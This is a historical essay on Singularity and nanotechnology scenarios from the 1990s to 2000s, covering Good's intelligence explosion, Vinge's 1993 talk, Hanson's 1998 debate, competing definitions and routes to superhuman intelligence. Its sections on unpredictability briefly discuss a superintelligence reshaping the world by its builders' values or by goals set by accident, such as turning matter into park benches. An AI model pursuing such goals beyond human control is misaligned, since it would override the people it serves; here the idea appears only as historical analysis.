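# Early Singularity scenarios: the outcomes proposed for advanced AI and nanotechnology, 1990s to 2000s

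## Who wrote the scenarios and where they were recorded

The technological Singularity is the expected transition in which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence. Between about 1993 and 2009, a small circle of science-fiction writers, computer scientists, philosophers and economists listed ways it might happen, fail to happen or end badly. They did the same for molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. They were trying to describe roughly what later writers call transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Little of their work first appeared in academic journals. They gave talks, argued on a mailing list, posted essays on their own web pages and wrote novels, and much of that record has since moved, changed or vanished.

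### The ideas they started from

The central argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, treats the 1965 article as the first clear statement of the idea. Luke Muehlhauser, in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on dangerous AI, traces it to a paper Good wrote in 1959 and says the mathematician John von Neumann came close to it a decade before that. Much of the later debate is about timing, because the argument gives a reason to expect a better machine but no reason to expect it within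 a week rather than in twenty years.

Several terms developed from Good's. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A hard takeoff takes hours or days, and a soft one takes years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who joined the circle as a teenager, used "seed AI" for a first AI built to understand and rewrite its own design. A seed AI could start well below human level.

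Good's argument depends on someone building a first machine, and Moore's law made that seem likely to happen soon. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was growing exponentially. In the popular version of the law, computing power doubles every 18 months to two years. Over thirty years, that is 15 to 20 doublings, which multiply computing power by about 33,000 to a million.

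Whether such a factor would suffice depended on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knew. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, described an August 1992 workshop in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). A minority of participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while most expected computers to match the brain's computing power in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by as much as ten orders of magnitude. At the pace of Moore's law, a factor of a thousand takes 15 to 20 years to close, and ten orders of magnitude take about 50 to 66.

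Fast hardware alone does not provide a mind. One proposed source was the upload, a mind copied from a brain and run as a computer emulation. In a mailing-list message, *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) remarked that uploading avoids most people's arguments that machine minds are impossible, though its simplest form yields only a human mind that runs faster. Another proposal, intelligence amplification, would raise human intelligence with computers, interfaces or biology instead of creating a separate mind.

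Molecular nanotechnology came from the American engineer Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) was the first book on the subject. Its central device is the assembler, a molecular machine that could build almost any stable structure, including copies of itself. Self-copying would make assemblers plentiful but also dangerous, since machines that copied themselves without limit might consume the biosphere by accident, an outcome known as gray goo. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, denied that non-biological assemblers were possible. Bostrom observed in 2005 that billions of dollars were going into research called nanotechnology, but that little of it fitted Drexler's plan.

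Vinge combined several of these ideas in a March 1993 talk at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that the technology to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes to it, three of which depended largely on better hardware. Most people who discussed superhuman minds were thinking of an AI project, but Vinge thought intelligence amplification was probably easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in humans.

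### Who they were and who paid

Many of the writers called themselves transhumanists, people who pursue radical human improvement through technology. Bell and Taillandier (2024), in *Cosmos-Politanism*, a history of transhumanist politics, start with socialist scientists in Britain after the First World War, including J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. Over the following decades, the movement's centre shifted to the United States, its politics moved from socialism to liberalism, and it came to favour computing and AI as well as biology. Bell and Taillandier describe a split after the Cold War between libertarian "extropians", who rejected state sovereignty, and people whose views were closer to Bostrom's, who wanted states and markets together to govern technology worldwide. Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, sorts the futures the movement imagined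 into three kinds (Promethean, spontaneous and scalar) and argues that the expected transition always combined continuity with radical change.

The Extropians gave the scenario writers a place to meet. Max More founded and edited their magazine, which ran to 17 issues according to Reboil's wiki article *Extropy*. He was also president of the Extropy Institute, whose mailing list opened in 1991.

The best record of the wider circle is the list of 34 people whom the economist Robin Hanson asked to comment on Vinge's writings in 1998. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) names them all. Thirteen wrote something: the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the Australian writer Damien Broderick, Bostrom, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson himself, Peter McCluskey, More, the physicist Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Yudkowsky.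 Those who did not comment included Good, Drexler, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long. The debate is therefore good evidence of what enthusiasts and friendly critics made of the founding ideas, but it doesn't show what Good or Drexler thought of the result.

Hardly anyone paid these people to write scenarios. NASA helped fund the symposium where Vinge spoke. Vinge had a post in a mathematics department, and Hanson held a health-policy fellowship at Berkeley during the 1998 debate. A founder of the Extropy Institute recalled, in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, that two graduate students had started it "with no money". In April 1999 Yudkowsky announced an offshoot of the Extropians list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about rather than just discuss it. Anyone could apply, but Yudkowsky had to approve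 each subscription. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, thought the movement was shorter of money than of intelligent people, and expected to relax the entry standards for any interested millionaire. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky became a research fellow, followed in July 2000. Its circle was still borrowing a chat server from the Extropy Institute when Yudkowsky, in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, invited people to an online meeting.

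Large sums of money came later, and Bell and Taillandier name Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel among the billionaires who now promote transhumanist projects. In the 1990s, the lack of money meant that the writers had no sponsors to answer to and no referees to review their work. In *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, a message from the last days of the debate, Hanson (1998) asked why he could find no coherent analysis published under editorial review if so many experts agreed on a sudden Singularity.

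### What survives

The Extropians list is the largest record, but it also has the largest gap. In its first years, subscribers paid to join and needed an author's permission to pass on a message. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, concluded that anything of value from that period was "essentially lost". A day later, More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, confirmed that the first five years had no archive and that a public one had begun a couple of weeks earlier. When Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria, More replied in a message with the same title that he had kept practically everything since 1991 or 1992 and believed at least a couple of others had too. The early messages may well still exist, but publishing them would require the consent of everyone who wrote them, which Muehlhauser calls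 nearly impossible. The gap includes the three years after Vinge's NASA talk, so outsiders cannot check who on the list first proposed what in response to it.

The record is much better from the middle of 1996, because every message carries its author's name and the time it was sent. Kane, in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors. Most of the web links in them are dead, and a gap of about a year and a half separates this archive from that of the successor list. For a long time a setting on the host site blocked search engines, so Wei Dai, a subscriber, put up a second copy. In a comment on Muehlhauser's timeline, he pointed out that the archive also holds messages from 1996 and 1997, which Muehlhauser had thought were private.

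The surviving text of Yudkowsky's 1999 announcement is missing the new list's name and all the web addresses. It also gives two launch dates, April 11th and "Sunday, March 11th", but only the April date fell on a Sunday.

The record of Hanson's debate is in better order. It consists of the thirteen comments, Vinge's replies, and 15 messages that Hanson picked from two weeks of open discussion on the Extropians list that September. Hanson wanted everyone to stick to Vinge's concept and selected messages to his own taste, but readers can see what he left out in the list archive. The comments were at a Berkeley web address when Hanson (1998) announced the event in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*. They are now at George Mason University, and links from the time no longer work. *The Transhumanist Reader* printed the debate fifteen years later as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity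 Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013). A library catalogue credits that version to eight of the thirteen commenters. Yudkowsky is not among them, so anyone who relies on the book may miss his contribution, which was the most extreme.

Vinge's 1993 talk was widely copied and exists in at least two wordings. In the NASA text, Vinge writes "I argue in this paper" that humanity stands on the edge of a great change. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a copy at Carnegie Mellon University, omits those words and states the change as fact. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, reprinted essays by many of these writers on the web and retitled this one *What is the Singularity?* The date on a reprint may be that of the talk, the posting or neither. Kurzweil's reprint (Vinge, 1993) has the date of the original talk, but its author note mentions *Rainbows End*, a novel that Vinge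 was still finishing in April 2005.

*Hardware Trends and Software Futures* (Vinge, 2005) consists of slides from a talk to the USENIX computing conference, with Vinge's headings and notes but not the words he spoke. The slides still show the address of a university server from which they have since moved. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's own index of his talks and essays from 1983 to 2013, omits them, so a reader who starts there will not learn that they exist.

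Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his web essay "Staring into the Singularity" on 18 November 1996, according to *Timeline of the rationality community*, and revised it afterwards, so a sentence in a later copy doesn't prove what he believed in 1996. His messages to SL4, a mailing list on superintelligent AI and related dangers that opened in February 2000, are more reliable evidence of his views at the time. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale of how startling an idea about the future is. The debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky held on a blog in late 2008 is the best preserved of these sources, because an edited book collects the posts and links to the originals.

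The *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, at first the *Journal of Transhumanism*, has what the web pages lack: numbered issues and a fixed text. Its contributors were often writing about themselves, however. Bostrom's 2005 history appeared there, and it names Bostrom among the people who had given reasons to expect human-level AI by the middle of the century. In 2002 the journal published Bostrom's paper on existential risks, meaning risks of extinction or of permanently and drastically cutting short what intelligent life from Earth could become. (Another of his terms, the singleton, means a world with one decision-maker at the highest level.)

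That paper began as a presentation at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. Bostrom described this origin to the institute's readers in a notice titled *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* and asked them for comments. The notice is still online, but its date and links to the paper are gone.

Novels describe the scenarios in the most detail, but they are the least reliable guide to what their writers believed, because a writer can imagine a future without expecting it. In a 1998 reply to Nielsen, Vinge could not remember whether he had made a certain claim about the post-Singularity world himself or given it to a character, "which is always safer". He listed related fiction for most of the scenarios in the 2005 slides. According to the Extropy Institute's founder, Charles Stross took many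 of the ideas in *Accelerando* from years of reading the Extropians mailing list.

### Lists, scenarios and forecasts

The main short lists cut up the future along different lines.

| Author | Year | Venue | What divides the entries | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | VISION-21 symposium | The means by which superhuman intelligence arises | 4 |
| Sandberg, as Broderick reported him | 1998 | Hanson's debate | What people mean by "singularity" | 3 |
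| Brin | 1998 | Hanson's debate | Whether society advances, destroys itself or retreats | 3 |
| Vinge | 1998 | Extropians list | Whether a Singularity happens and how fast | 3 |
| Bostrom | 2002 | *Journal of Evolution and Technology* | How humanity loses its future | 4 |
| Vinge | 2005 | USENIX conference | What becomes of exponential growth in hardware; one entry stands outside this scheme | 4 |

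The lists divide the outcomes in different ways, so an entry in one is seldom an alternative to an entry in another. For example, an AI project, the first of Vinge's routes in 1993, could lead to a hard or a soft takeoff. Entries can also overlap within a single list. Brin listed "some form of 'singularity'" and self-destruction as separate options, and Vinge replied that his version of the singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity.

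Vinge was comfortable with such overlaps because he offered scenarios. A scenario is a possible course of events described for planning, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a date. He opened the 2005 slides by warning against trend extrapolations, "however sophisticated", and against any single grand projection. He recommended working out several credible scenarios that mark the extremes of what might happen, then watching for symptoms of each, taking the opportunities it offers and perhaps preventing it. He also asked planners to admit that no set of scenarios covers every surprise.

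Writers had different preferences about how many scenarios to write. In the 1998 debate, Porter proposed listing every assumption on which the scenarios differed and making each one an axis of a matrix, so that empty cells would show which scenarios nobody had yet worked out. Vinge replied that planners often do better with three or four scenarios and a few wild cards, though he found the matrix attractive for the Singularity. He also said that his own scenarios were not consistent with one another, and he did not consider this a fault.

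A symptom is useful evidence only if it is more likely under one scenario than under another. In the same replies, Vinge gave the example of a scenario in which software never gets past a certain complexity and no Singularity comes. Large computer projects would continue to fail painfully, but some would also fail on the way to a Singularity, so these failures are weak evidence. The way programmers work is better evidence. Vinge would bet on a limit to software complexity if they continue to specify each step of a system in advance, but on the Singularity if they begin to get results from very powerful hardware by unpredictable, biological methods.

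A drawback of listing scenarios is that the list can hardly be wrong. Vinge's three-way division of 1998 includes the case in which no Singularity happens or nobody can recognise it, so one of its entries is bound to fit. Critics can still ask whether the cases are clearly separated, whether the listed symptoms would tell them apart, and whether the list leaves out something that later occurs.

Forecasts are easier to check than scenarios. *A double feature on the Extropians* looks back at dates that Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five other Extropians assigned in 1995 to future technologies. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is also a forecast, and it appears in the essay from which most of the later scenarios derive. Forecasts and scenarios often appear together in this literature. In September 1998 Vinge set out his three cases "for planning purposes" and then, in the same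 message, ranked the outcomes as he would bet on them, with a very hard takeoff first and no Singularity second. He called the exercise "really foolish" and recorded its time to the second.

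## What the writers meant by the Singularity

In his 1993 essay, Vinge described the Singularity as a point at which our old models stop working and a new reality takes over. He borrowed the word from mathematics and general relativity, where a smooth, simple model breaks down at a singularity. Von Neumann had used it before him. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history.

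The metaphor does not specify why the model fails. Change might become too fast to follow, minds smarter than ours might be making the decisions, or the future might be too strange to imagine. Writers soon used "Singularity" for all of these and for several other things.

### Competing definitions

In a 1998 comment on Vinge, reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More 2013), Bostrom distinguished three claims in Vinge's account of the Singularity. "Verticality" is a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. "Unpredictability" is a point in time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether they were all part of the definition. He asked whether, if superhuman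 AI arrived and progress became extremely fast but the future stayed predictable, there would have been no Singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed.

Vinge replied that Verticality was only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He claimed only that superhuman intelligence looked achievable if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that later progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He also denied that anything would become infinite.

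Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, had already divided the meanings differently, as Broderick reported in the same debate. In the Transcension, people use augmentation or uploading to become something more than human and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is the steepest part of an S-shaped curve of progress, after which progress slows. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which the world is too weird for us to predict or understand. The Wall is the same as Bostrom's Unpredictability, but the Transcension has no counterpart in his list because it concerns what becomes of people, and a superintelligent machine could leave them much as they were.

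By 2007 the word had spread beyond this circle, and Yudkowsky (2007) sorted its users into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The Accelerating Change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so future inventions can be dated fairly precisely. The Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind or, in the strong form, absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky put himself and Good in the Intelligence Explosion school, whose core claim is Good's feedback loop. The strong form adds that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence rises sharply until it reaches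 physical limits.

Yudkowsky mainly argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone who predicts the computers of 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is trying to outguess a superior mind, which the strong Event Horizon claim rules out. They also assume that progress will continue at its old pace, while the strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that it will be much faster.

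The name "Event Horizon" fits Vinge less well than it seems. He had already settled for "less understandable" nine years earlier. When a list of the schools like the 2007 one appeared in *FAI FAQ draft*, a set of answers for newcomers to AI safety, a commenter pointed out that Vinge's 1993 essay mentions neither event horizons nor black holes. Another noted that physics works at an event horizon and breaks down only at or near the singularity.

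The longest list is from 2010, when Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings from the literature.

| | Meaning | What happens | A proponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil |
| B | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Gary Flake, computer scientist |
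| C | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good |
| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates a smarter-than-human mind | The Singularity Institute |
| E | Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vernor Vinge |
| F | Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation | Valentin Turchin, cyberneticist |
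| G | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Didier Sornette, physicist |
| H | Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down | Theodore Modis, forecaster |
| I | Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time | Few, if any; perhaps Frank Tipler, physicist |

Sandberg thought most uses fell into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. These roughly match Bostrom's three entries and Yudkowsky's three schools, although Bostrom's Superintelligence requires only that someone create a superhuman mind (D), while Yudkowsky's third school also requires the feedback loop (C). The last row is nearly empty because almost nobody in the debate thought that something would become infinite, but some critics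 took "singularity" to mean this and dismissed the whole idea as unphysical.

### Whether one claim can hold without another

The definitions would be a minor matter of wording if all the claims came true or failed together, but they need not.

Superintelligence could arrive without any acceleration in progress. Sandberg describes a model in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line from far below it. People pay little attention to differences between very stupid machines, so they see almost no progress for a long time. Progress then seems sudden when the machines cross the fairly narrow range of human ability.

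Extremely fast change could also come without superintelligence. Sandberg concluded from several economic models that growth would become very rapid if people could cheaply copy skilled minds (a later section covers the equations). The copies would not have to be smarter than the originals. Bostrom expected advanced nanotechnology without superintelligence to bring very fast progress by today's standards but no singularity, because designing complex products would still take several years.

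The future can be unpredictable without either. Alexander Chislenko, an AI theorist who took part in the 1998 debate, thought most people had already reached the prediction horizon, because they had no working model of where technology was taking society. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on where the observer stands. This makes the prediction horizon hard to use as a test. Experts are also usually poor at long-range forecasting, as Sandberg remarked, so a run of failed forecasts would not show that a Singularity was under way.

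The inflexion point differs even more from the other meanings. If nature holds only a finite amount of useful knowledge, discovery will speed up, reach its fastest rate at the inflexion point and then slow down, whether or not anyone builds a superhuman mind. In More and Vita-More's volume, D. J. LePoire fits such a curve to the history of physics and puts its midpoint at 1925, so by this definition physics has already had its singularity. Yudkowsky objected that the definition comes with no argument, since nothing in particular follows from having reached the inflexion point.

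For scenario writers, the most important case is a superintelligence whose behaviour is predictable. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong Event Horizon claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, you must play chess at its level. But a spectator who cannot foresee its moves can still predict that it will beat an amateur. Knowing a system's goal and competence is often enough to predict the result. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn as much of the universe's matter as possible into park benches. Anyone who knew its purpose could predict that it would make a great many benches, though nobody could say how.

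Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't necessarily support the others. A long run of Moore's law supports accelerating change, and it makes a superhuman mind somewhat more likely by providing hardware, but it gives little reason to think such a mind would be incomprehensible.

### The argument that nothing can be predicted

Unpredictability threatened the scenario writers' whole project. Vinge had written of an "opaque wall across the future", and Hanson complained in 1998 that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people who tried to analyse what lay behind it. Nobody in the debate set out the case for giving up in full, but its parts fit together like this:

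1. Once superhuman minds exist, their decisions will shape most of what happens.
2. Predicting a mind's decisions takes a mind at least as intelligent.
3. No human being is that intelligent.
4. So nobody can predict anything about the world after superhuman minds arrive.
5. Scenarios are useful only if people can judge some to be likelier than others, or can see how choices made now would affect them.
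6. So there is no point in writing scenarios for that world.

*Event Horizon Thesis* (steven0461, 2012) states the short proof usually given for the second premise: anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would be a superintelligence too. This shows only that we can't predict every decision, while the fourth step needs the much stronger conclusion that we can't predict anything at all.

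Writers often used an analogy in place of the missing part: a posthuman will be to us as we are to an insect, and insects have no idea what people are doing. Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, objected to this in July 1998 and posted the objection again when Hanson's debate opened. He argued that an insect probably understands nothing at all, so its failure to understand people tells us little. It does have a model of the world built into its instincts, and the fair test is whether that model works on humans in as much detail as the insect needs. It often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off humanity for a very long time. By the same reasoning, we might predict simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

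Finney's objection is enough to reject the analogy, but it is only slightly reassuring. Butterflies evolved instincts for dealing with large animals over many generations, as those that reacted wrongly died. People would not have been through any such selection with superhuman minds.

Hanson argued that the gap between us and posthumans differs in kind from the gap between goldfish and us. Goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly. Humans can, and with language and enough time they can follow explanations of things far outside their experience. Groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one member to grasp. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, compared human and superhuman minds to two computers with different amounts of memory, in contrast to a wristwatch, which is not a computer at all. Vinge admitted he had no decisive answer to Hanson. He kept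 his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but said he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible. In that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind, but have extraordinarily good intuition supplied by the processes beneath it.

Nielsen questioned what "unpredictable" meant. An event is predictable to some degree whenever we have grounds to think one outcome more likely than another, as most people did before Bill Clinton beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American election. We can also rule some things out, such as signalling faster than light, which appears to be impossible for any mind, however clever. In 1982 two groups of physicists proved from facts known since the 1920s that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, so we may learn more limits of this kind without any new physics. Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could predict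 social and political institutions, the subject of most of the scenarios.

Bostrom replied that some large-scale behaviour was already foreseeable, such as expansion into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also proposed what he called the track hypothesis, which bases its prediction on the values of the people who build the first superintelligence. On this hypothesis, they can choose its values, and it will have the values they choose unless they make a serious mistake. It will not rebel in favour of some worthier goal, because the urge to do so is at most a feature of human psychology. Its technology will then let it reshape the world to fit its values. Each value that influential people might plausibly hold at the time therefore defines an end state, in which matter is arranged to contain as much as possible of whatever is valued. Once events are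 on a track towards one of these states, they will continue until they reach it. Predicting the far future would therefore require a fairly short list of plausible values and some idea of which one will shape the outcome.

Bostrom acknowledged that knowing a superintelligence's goals might still tell us little about what the future would look like. For example, even if we knew that it wanted to maximise pleasure, we might not be able to work out which physical structures contain the most pleasure or what that pleasure would feel like.

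A more serious weakness is that the hypothesis holds only if nobody makes a serious mistake. A goal given to a superintelligence by accident would also shape the future, but we could not predict how from what the builders wanted. The hypothesis also assumes that a superintelligence keeps the goals it starts with. Yudkowsky's contribution to the same debate assumed instead that moral questions have true answers and that a superintelligence would be better than we are at finding and acting on them. If so, the builders' values would matter far less. The link Bostrom drew between goals and outcomes is still enough to refute the claim that we can know nothing, but not enough to establish which future to expect.

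Bostrom also pointed out that accepting Unpredictability would leave nobody with a reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since nobody could foresee how present actions affect the world after it. This is not evidence that the claim is false, and some people who accept a version of it conclude that we do have reason to act. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* cites the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote about "singular points" such as a rock balanced on a mountainside, where an imperceptible push decides which of two valleys it falls into. On this view, people need to act before the rock moves because nobody can predict the outcome from the top. But the argument requires that people can tell a good valley from a bad one, so anyone who makes it must give up the claim that we can know nothing about what follows the Singularity.

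Vinge never accepted that scenarios were pointless. He enjoyed speculating about superhumans, though he usually admitted first that he had no business doing so, and he invented the physics of his "Zones" novels partly to make room for such speculation. He also had a practical reason: if the transition turned out to be slow, he wrote, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death". On the first full day of the debate, Vinge mostly satisfied Hanson that he did not literally mean "unknowable", and Hanson found little to object to in the milder wording.

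With that wording the argument fails at the fourth step, because some guesses about a future that is harder to understand are still better than others. But the milder claim is also much less distinctive. Nine days later Hanson stopped trying to keep the discussion on Vinge's concept, which by then seemed to him to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

### The comparison with religion

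Sandberg worried more about how the idea of the Transcension affected people's thinking than about whether it was true. He considered it the most dangerous of his three versions of the Singularity because it was the most overwhelming. Discussions tended to end with someone declaring that nothing could be predicted about the world after the Singularity, much as a believer might end one with "It is the Will of God". People easily came to see the event as destiny and felt helpless.

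Brin placed the Singularity in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state of existence through knowledge and skill instead of prayer. His earlier examples included Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, the nuclear enthusiasm of the 1950s and the space colonies of the 1970s. He observed that such dreams often went with contempt for ordinary society, which is "often unkind to bright philosophers, or nerds". Yet Brin thought a singularity of some kind highly likely. One of his reasons was that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", which is more a reason to hope for a singularity than to expect one.

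The writers gave their critics plenty of material. In 1998 Yudkowsky declared that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity, and suggested "Techno-Rapture" as a name for its final stage. Vinge said he felt "great emotional resonance" with this contribution and distrusted it for that reason. Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, and Vinge noted that many of the most successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true. He suspected that he himself had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need.

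The resemblance doesn't show whether the claims are correct. People can want something to be true for bad reasons even when there are good reasons to believe it, and Good's argument about machines that design machines contains no premise about salvation. Vinge didn't promise salvation either, since he thought the Singularity could involve the destruction of humanity. He also named developments that would count as evidence against it, which prophets seldom do. The comparison fits the Transcension best and barely applies to the inflexion point, after which progress only slows. Yudkowsky later complained that people who hadn't heard of any of the three theses kept inventing a fourth, "Apocalyptism", in which crazy nerds believe that some unspecified huge thing is going to happen.

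If the Singularity appeals to people for reasons unrelated to its truth, as the comparison with religion suggests, then the number of intelligent people who believe in it is weaker evidence for it. The comparison has also lasted. In the introduction to *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview in Scientific American, a journalist compared Yudkowsky's beliefs to a geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead.

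### Why researchers stopped using the word

Some participants in the 1998 debate were already dissatisfied with the word "Singularity". Peter McCluskey blamed its mathematical associations for apocalyptic thinking and suggested replacing it with "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Vinge liked "the transcendence" because it did not suggest that anything became infinite, but he recognized that it sounded religious. Hanson called the concept an "elephant that becomes all things to all people", and Yudkowsky replied that he was asking about Earth's Singularity, not Vinge's idea of it. They disagreed about whether they were discussing a concept or a coming event, which made a shared definition unlikely.

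Sandberg reported that by 2010 some critics wanted to abandon the term. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom credited Vinge and Kurzweil with popularising the idea but dropped the word because people had used it in too many senses and it had acquired millenarian overtones. Eden (2016), in *The Technological Singularity*, tried to rescue the term by arguing that all careful accounts share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. These criteria exclude several of Sandberg's nine meanings, including the inflexion point. They also exclude a superintelligence that arrives by steady, unaccelerated progress, which most people would surely want the word to cover.

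Some philosophers still debate "the singularity hypothesis", but most researchers now use a separate term for each claim. The wiki on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's circle, describes the Singularity as a term with several meanings and links to separate entries on the intelligence explosion, the event horizon thesis, and hard and soft takeoff. Of the old claims, absolute unpredictability has the least influence on current work. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects that AI capable of replacing human researchers will compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and it recommends starting work now on the rights of digital beings and on property claims in space.

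## Routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge called superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity and thought that, without it, technology would bring only a glut of riches that people never properly absorbed. He and Broderick both listed ways it might arise. Their lists overlap a good deal, but Broderick's has separate entries for uploads and nanotechnology, and for people who set out to cause a Singularity.

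### Vinge's lists from 1993 to 2010

In 1993 Vinge proposed that superhuman intelligence could come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, from computer interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent, or from biological improvement of the brain.

For AI, Vinge expected many false starts with the software, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He thought the breakthrough might surprise even the people responsible, and imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they were just adjusting some parameters. Once a machine matched human intelligence, he had little doubt that a more intelligent one would follow shortly.

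In the network route, people supply the intelligence and faster links and larger archives let them pool it, so no machine has to think by itself. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a fuller text of the talk, suggested that the Internet might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. Vinge's evidence was USENET, a system of discussion groups where administrators traded advice. He suspected that the computer systems of the day would break under their own complexity without this exchange.

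Another proposed route was to improve the interface between people and computers. Vinge thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. The next step was a direct link to the brain. Even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would require an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new channel to a finished brain would be harder still, so Vinge proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop around the electrodes.

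He said least about biology, the only one of the four routes that didn't depend largely on better computers.

Vinge treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence, and in 2010 he still considered it one of the strongest arguments for a Singularity. Its strength depends on whether the routes fail independently. Suppose each of four routes has a 30% chance of success. If the chances are independent, at least one route succeeds about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). If a single obstacle would block all four, the chance stays at 30%. Vinge's routes are partly independent. An end to progress in hardware would hurt three of them, whereas a brain much more complicated than expected would hinder AI but hardly affect people who pool their knowledge over a network.

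In notes for a talk to the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) changed the list. He grouped interfaces and biology together as forms of intelligence amplification. He gave separate entries to an Internet that itself becomes alive and intelligent, and to "fine-grained distributed systems", meaning huge numbers of small processors spread through everyday objects.

He cited *Metaman*, a 1993 book by the biophysicist Gregory Stock, for the idea of a living Internet. Moravec's review of the book, *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, describes how Stock compared society to the first animals. About half a billion years ago, some single-celled creatures became so dependent on one another that they turned into animals, with abilities that none of the cells had. Stock argued that trade and communication had done the same to human beings over the previous century. The resulting organism, Metaman,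 stores its memory in minds, libraries and data banks. Its nerves are the flows of mail, messages and travellers, and it makes decisions through countless separate choices in markets, politics and engineering. Moravec found this convincing but thought Stock overstated how long people would remain useful parts of the organism. He also pointed out that a single organism concentrates all the risk in one place.

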